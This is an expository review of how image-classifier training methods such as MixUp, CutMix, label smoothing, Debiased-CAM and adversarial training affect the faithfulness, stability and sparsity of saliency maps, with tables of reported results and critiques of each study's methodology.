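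Earlier papers reported that networks trained with CutMix and SaliencyMix were better at locating objects. The usual localisation test keeps the part of a map above a threshold, draws the smallest box around it, and measures how well this box overlaps with one drawn by a person. Won and colleagues object that the box depends on the threshold and doesn't reflect how the saliency is distributed inside it. Two maps could produce the same box even if one has its highest scores on a fish and the other on the water just around it. Training with these methods also tends to broaden the highlights, which can improve the box even if much of the added saliency falls on the background.

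They therefore measured the share of a map's total saliency that fell inside the annotated box. On ImageNet, ordinary training had the highest average share, 0.559, while the five mixing methods ranged from 0.476 to 0.530. Much of this difference comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose share fell from 0.651 to 0.362 with SaliencyMix. Without that explainer, the averages are 0.536 for ordinary training and 0.505 for SaliencyMix. A map that stays inside the box is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

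### Subtracting the effect of random removal

To measure faithfulness, Won and colleagues removed small squares of the image, least salient first, and recorded the area under the confidence curve. This score also rises when a network simply tolerates missing squares, so they subtracted the area for random removal, averaged over five random orders per image. They call the result Inter-Model Deletion. In the notation used for removal curves, with $\rho$ for a random ranking, it is

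$$A(\bar\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\rho \, A(\rho)$$

The ordering gap instead compares the least-salient-first curve with the most-salient-first curve. Inter-Model Deletion therefore does not directly test whether removing the most salient squares first lowers confidence quickly. The scores in the table are averages over the five explainers.

| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet | Least salient first, ImageNet | Random order, ImageNet | Inter-Model Deletion, ImageNet | Inter-Model Deletion, CIFAR-10 |
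|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.32 | 68.14 | 16.00 | 52.13 | 27.53 |
| MixUp | 77.42 | 68.45 | 18.69 | 49.76 | 12.15 |
| CutMix | 78.60 | 65.39 | 19.23 | 46.16 | 15.69 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.74 | 66.30 | 20.49 | 45.82 | 17.96 |
| RecursiveMix | 79.20 | 73.79 | 21.16 | 52.63 | 19.48 |
| PixMix | 77.40 | 76.08 | 27.22 | 48.85 | 24.26 |

(The paper gives 63.14 as the ordinary network's average for least-salient-first removal, but the five scores behind it average 68.14.)

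On ImageNet, PixMix scored almost eight points higher than ordinary training before the subtraction and more than three points lower after it. Across the ImageNet networks, the score before subtraction had a correlation of 0.87 with the score for random removal, so it mostly ranked the networks by how well they tolerated missing squares. After the subtraction, the correlation was −0.19.

Won and colleagues conclude that mixing images makes saliency maps less faithful to the model. On CIFAR-10, all five mixing methods scored below ordinary training. On ImageNet, four did, and the fifth, RecursiveMix, scored half a point higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Won and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer with two methods that mix its internal representations of patches. Using both lowered its average score across saliency methods from 34.30 to 31.20. About three-quarters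 of that drop came from Grad-CAM, whose score fell from 33.73 to 24.23.

Won and colleagues then tested the two ingredients of MixUp separately. Training on blended images with an unmixed label, taken from the image with the larger share of the blend, lowered the average from 27.53 to 18.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 52.13 to 51.11 on ImageNet. Training on intact images with mixed labels lowered it more, to 13.43 and 45.66. Mixed labels therefore seem to lower the average more than mixed images do, and Won and colleagues suggest keeping labels unmixed where explanations matter, for example in medicine.

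### Less confident networks

Training on mixed labels also makes a network less confident, which alone could lower Inter-Model Deletion. Like the ordering gap, subtracting the random curve cancels an equal shift in both curves but not a change of scale.

Won and colleagues' experiment with label smoothing makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the label and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes, so the correct class gets

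$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct class gets 0.55 and every other class gets 0.05. If a network learned these labels exactly, its confidence would span a range of 0.5 instead of 1. If its curves kept their shape, every Inter-Model Deletion score would fall by half even though the maps had not changed.

This is close to what happened on CIFAR-10 to SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which kept between 55% and 57% of their original scores. But Grad-CAM's score fell from 27.87 to 0.14, so its ranking was no better than a random one. A smaller confidence range can't explain that, so label smoothing did damage the Grad-CAM maps on this network. On ImageNet, the average score over all explainers fell by only 24%, less than halved confidence alone would cause. Won and colleagues' general claim about labels is therefore well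 supported for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 and much less certain elsewhere. Dividing each curve by the network's confidence on the intact image would have removed most of the ambiguity.

Won and colleagues also tried to repair the MixUp and CutMix networks by fine-tuning them for ten passes to increase Inter-Model Deletion, using Grad-CAM to choose the squares. The average score across explainers rose from 12.15 to 18.27 for MixUp and from 15.69 to 19.14 for CutMix. For MixUp, the explainers not used in the fine-tuning gained 5.1 to 7.0 points, compared with 7.1 for Grad-CAM. For CutMix, IBA gained about as much as Grad-CAM (5.1 points), but the other three gained only 1.9 to 2.9. However, the fine-tuning optimised the quantity that the test measures, and restoring the networks' confidence could have raised the scores for all explainers. A control network, fine-tuned for equally long without the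 new objective, would show how much of the gain came from the objective. Even after the repair, both networks scored lower than the one trained without mixed images.

### Rotated, shifted and recoloured photographs

Ordinary augmentation more often rotates, shifts or recolours a single image, so that the network learns to give the same answer regardless. One might hope that its saliency maps would become equally steady. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested this on ImageNet photographs. They expect a map to stay the same when the brightness, hue or saturation changes, and to move with the object when someone rotates, shifts or rescales the photograph. For a transformation $t$, these two requirements are

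$$\Phi(f, t(x)) = \Phi(f, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(f, t(x)) = t\big(\Phi(f, x)\big)$$

The researchers applied each transformation with increasing strength until the confidence had fallen by at least 10% on average. At each strength they computed the correlation between the expected map and the actual one. Their score divides the area under this correlation curve by the area under the confidence curve, after shifting both curves to start at 1. A score below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-50 trained with a wide range of augmentations.

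| Explainer | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 |
| LRP, positive contributions only in the convolutional layers | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 |

The maps were less stable than the predictions in most cases, especially when the object moved. The input gradient scored low partly because the comparison was between single pixels. Its highlights are scattered, so a small shift can greatly reduce the correlation even if the highlights still cover the same part of the fish.

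Tětková and Hansen compared a network trained on a broad range of image transformations with one trained only on cropped, flipped and partly erased images. They found a negligible difference in how stable the networks' saliency maps were under changes in brightness. Both networks were trained with some augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with none.

A stable map can still be unfaithful. A map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be stable under changes in colour, whatever parts of the image the network used. Tětková and Hansen measured faithfulness separately by blacking out the most salient 20% of the pixels and recording the relative fall in confidence. Guided Backpropagation scored poorly on this test despite its stability, which they attribute to the method redrawing the image. The three versions of LRP they tried scored well on both stability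 and faithfulness. But one version passes down only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, so its stability may partly reflect its insensitivity to the later layers.

Conversely, a faithful map may have to change when the image is augmented. A network might recognise a fish by its orange colour in the original photograph and by its outline in a copy where the fish is blue, with equally high confidence in both. A stability score would then penalise the map for correctly showing that the network used different features.

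### Training for the map of the clean image

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, build the requirement of a stable map into the training. They were interested in photographs that are blurred, have the wrong colour balance or were taken in the dark. In one blurred photograph of a man with a fish, the Grad-CAM map for "fish" marked the man. Their method works as follows:

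1. Train an ordinary network on clean images and compute its Grad-CAM maps $\tilde M$.
2. Make a blurred or recoloured copy of each image.
3. Train a second network on the copies, with maps $\hat M$, to reduce the loss

$$L_y(y, \hat y) + \omega_M \, L_M(\tilde M, \hat M)$$

The first term is the classification loss, and the second is the mean squared difference between the two maps, weighted by $\omega_M$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean image's map is correct and define the new map's faithfulness as its correlation with the clean image's map.

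This property differs from faithfulness, which is defined for a map and its own classifier, because it compares the maps of two networks for two images. Zhang and colleagues say that the map of a blurred image represents what is important to the network's prediction for that image. If the network did use the man to predict "fish", the map that marked him was faithful, and an engineer would want to see it.

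On blurred images from wearable cameras, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the correlation with the clean maps by up to 229%, while ordinary fine-tuning on blurred copies raised it by less than 44%. Fine-tuning on recoloured images left accuracy about the same and made the maps less like the clean ones. Their method also improved the predictions, which suggests that the clean maps guided the network towards useful evidence. But a network can learn to produce a required map without relying on the regions the map marks, and their simulations measured only the quality of the predictions and the agreement between maps. Removing the marked region from the blurred images would test whether the second network uses it.

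In a user study, 32 people rated how well each map represented the image's label. In the comparison using blurred images, the map for the clean image averaged 7.83 out of 10. The new method's maps for the blurred images averaged 6.00 to 7.21, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's averaged 3.05 to 4.98. These ratings measure plausibility, since participants judged the maps by whether they marked the object.

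### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a copy altered to increase the network's loss as much as possible. Each pixel value may change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and the label stays the same.

A linear classifier shows why this makes gradient maps sparser, meaning that they concentrate on fewer pixels. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let $w^T x$ be the score. The worst alteration $\delta$ moves every pixel against its weight, so

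$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y \, w^T (x + \delta) = y \, w^T x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training now penalizes each weight in proportion to its size. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and two pixels, one on the fish and one in the background, have small positive weights. If the fish pixel contributes 0.5 per unit of weight to the correct answer on average, training tends to increase its weight, because 0.5 is more than the penalty of 0.1. If the background pixel contributes only 0.02, its weight shrinks to zero.

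*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for one-layer networks. Adversarial training also produced sparser Integrated Gradients maps in convolutional networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing. Directly penalising the sum of the absolute weights worked almost as well for one-layer models but much less well for the deeper networks, so small weights alone do not explain the effect in deeper networks.

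In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with two layers. They study a training objective that is closely related to adversarial training and equivalent to it for some losses. As the network and the data grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the best balance between low complexity and a small average of

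$$\sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

This sum appears because the attacker may change each pixel by up to the same amount. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the penalty would be on the Euclidean length of the gradient, which doesn't favour zeros in the same way. The sparsity therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of attack, not just on how many pixels contain evidence.

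An adversarially trained network's sparse gradient map is correct in the sense that small changes to the dark pixels hardly affect the network's output. The noisier map from before adversarial training may also have been correct, since the earlier network may have been sensitive to those pixels. Better evidence of a real improvement comes from BlockMNIST, where the location of the class-relevant features was known and adversarially trained networks showed much less feature leakage.

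### Adding feature-map smoothing

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined adversarial training with a small change to the architecture. After the network's first block, they blur the feature maps, recombine them with learned weights, and add the result to the originals. The blurring is meant to suppress the abrupt changes between neighbouring cells that make gradients erratic. They trained three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet). They then tested the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

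Each cell in the table gives the scores for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally salient and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the saliency. Output instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores, over small alterations to the image that leave the predicted label the same. The ROAD score is the average fall when the most salient pixels are removed and filled in from their neighbours.

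| Dataset and explainer | Sparsity | Output instability (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
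| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette, input gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues claim only that smoothing preserves faithfulness, and the ROAD scores support that. Compared with adversarial training alone, adding smoothing raised the score in three rows, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. Adversarial training scored higher than ordinary training in three rows, but the scores for Fashion-MNIST fell slightly. The increases could come from more fragile networks rather than better maps, because the study tested each network with its own maps and doesn't report the effect of removing pixels at random.

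Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image, and smoothing made them more stable still. However, output instability got worse with adversarial training in every row, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss. The researchers take this to mean that the maps fluctuate even when the class scores barely change. The way they compute the measure may contribute. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which reduces the denominator, and a sparse map has many values near zero, where a tiny change is large in relative terms. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a more basic objection to methods that stabilise maps under attack: a stable map doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features.

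These networks had sparser maps but were less accurate. Chalasani and colleagues had found that adversarial training with a suitable $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy only slightly, but in this study it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Smoothing lowered the ImageNette figure further, to 66.6%.

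People nevertheless preferred the new maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, without saying which network produced each map. The students rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5, averaging 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The ordinary network, which they trusted least, was about ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary images.
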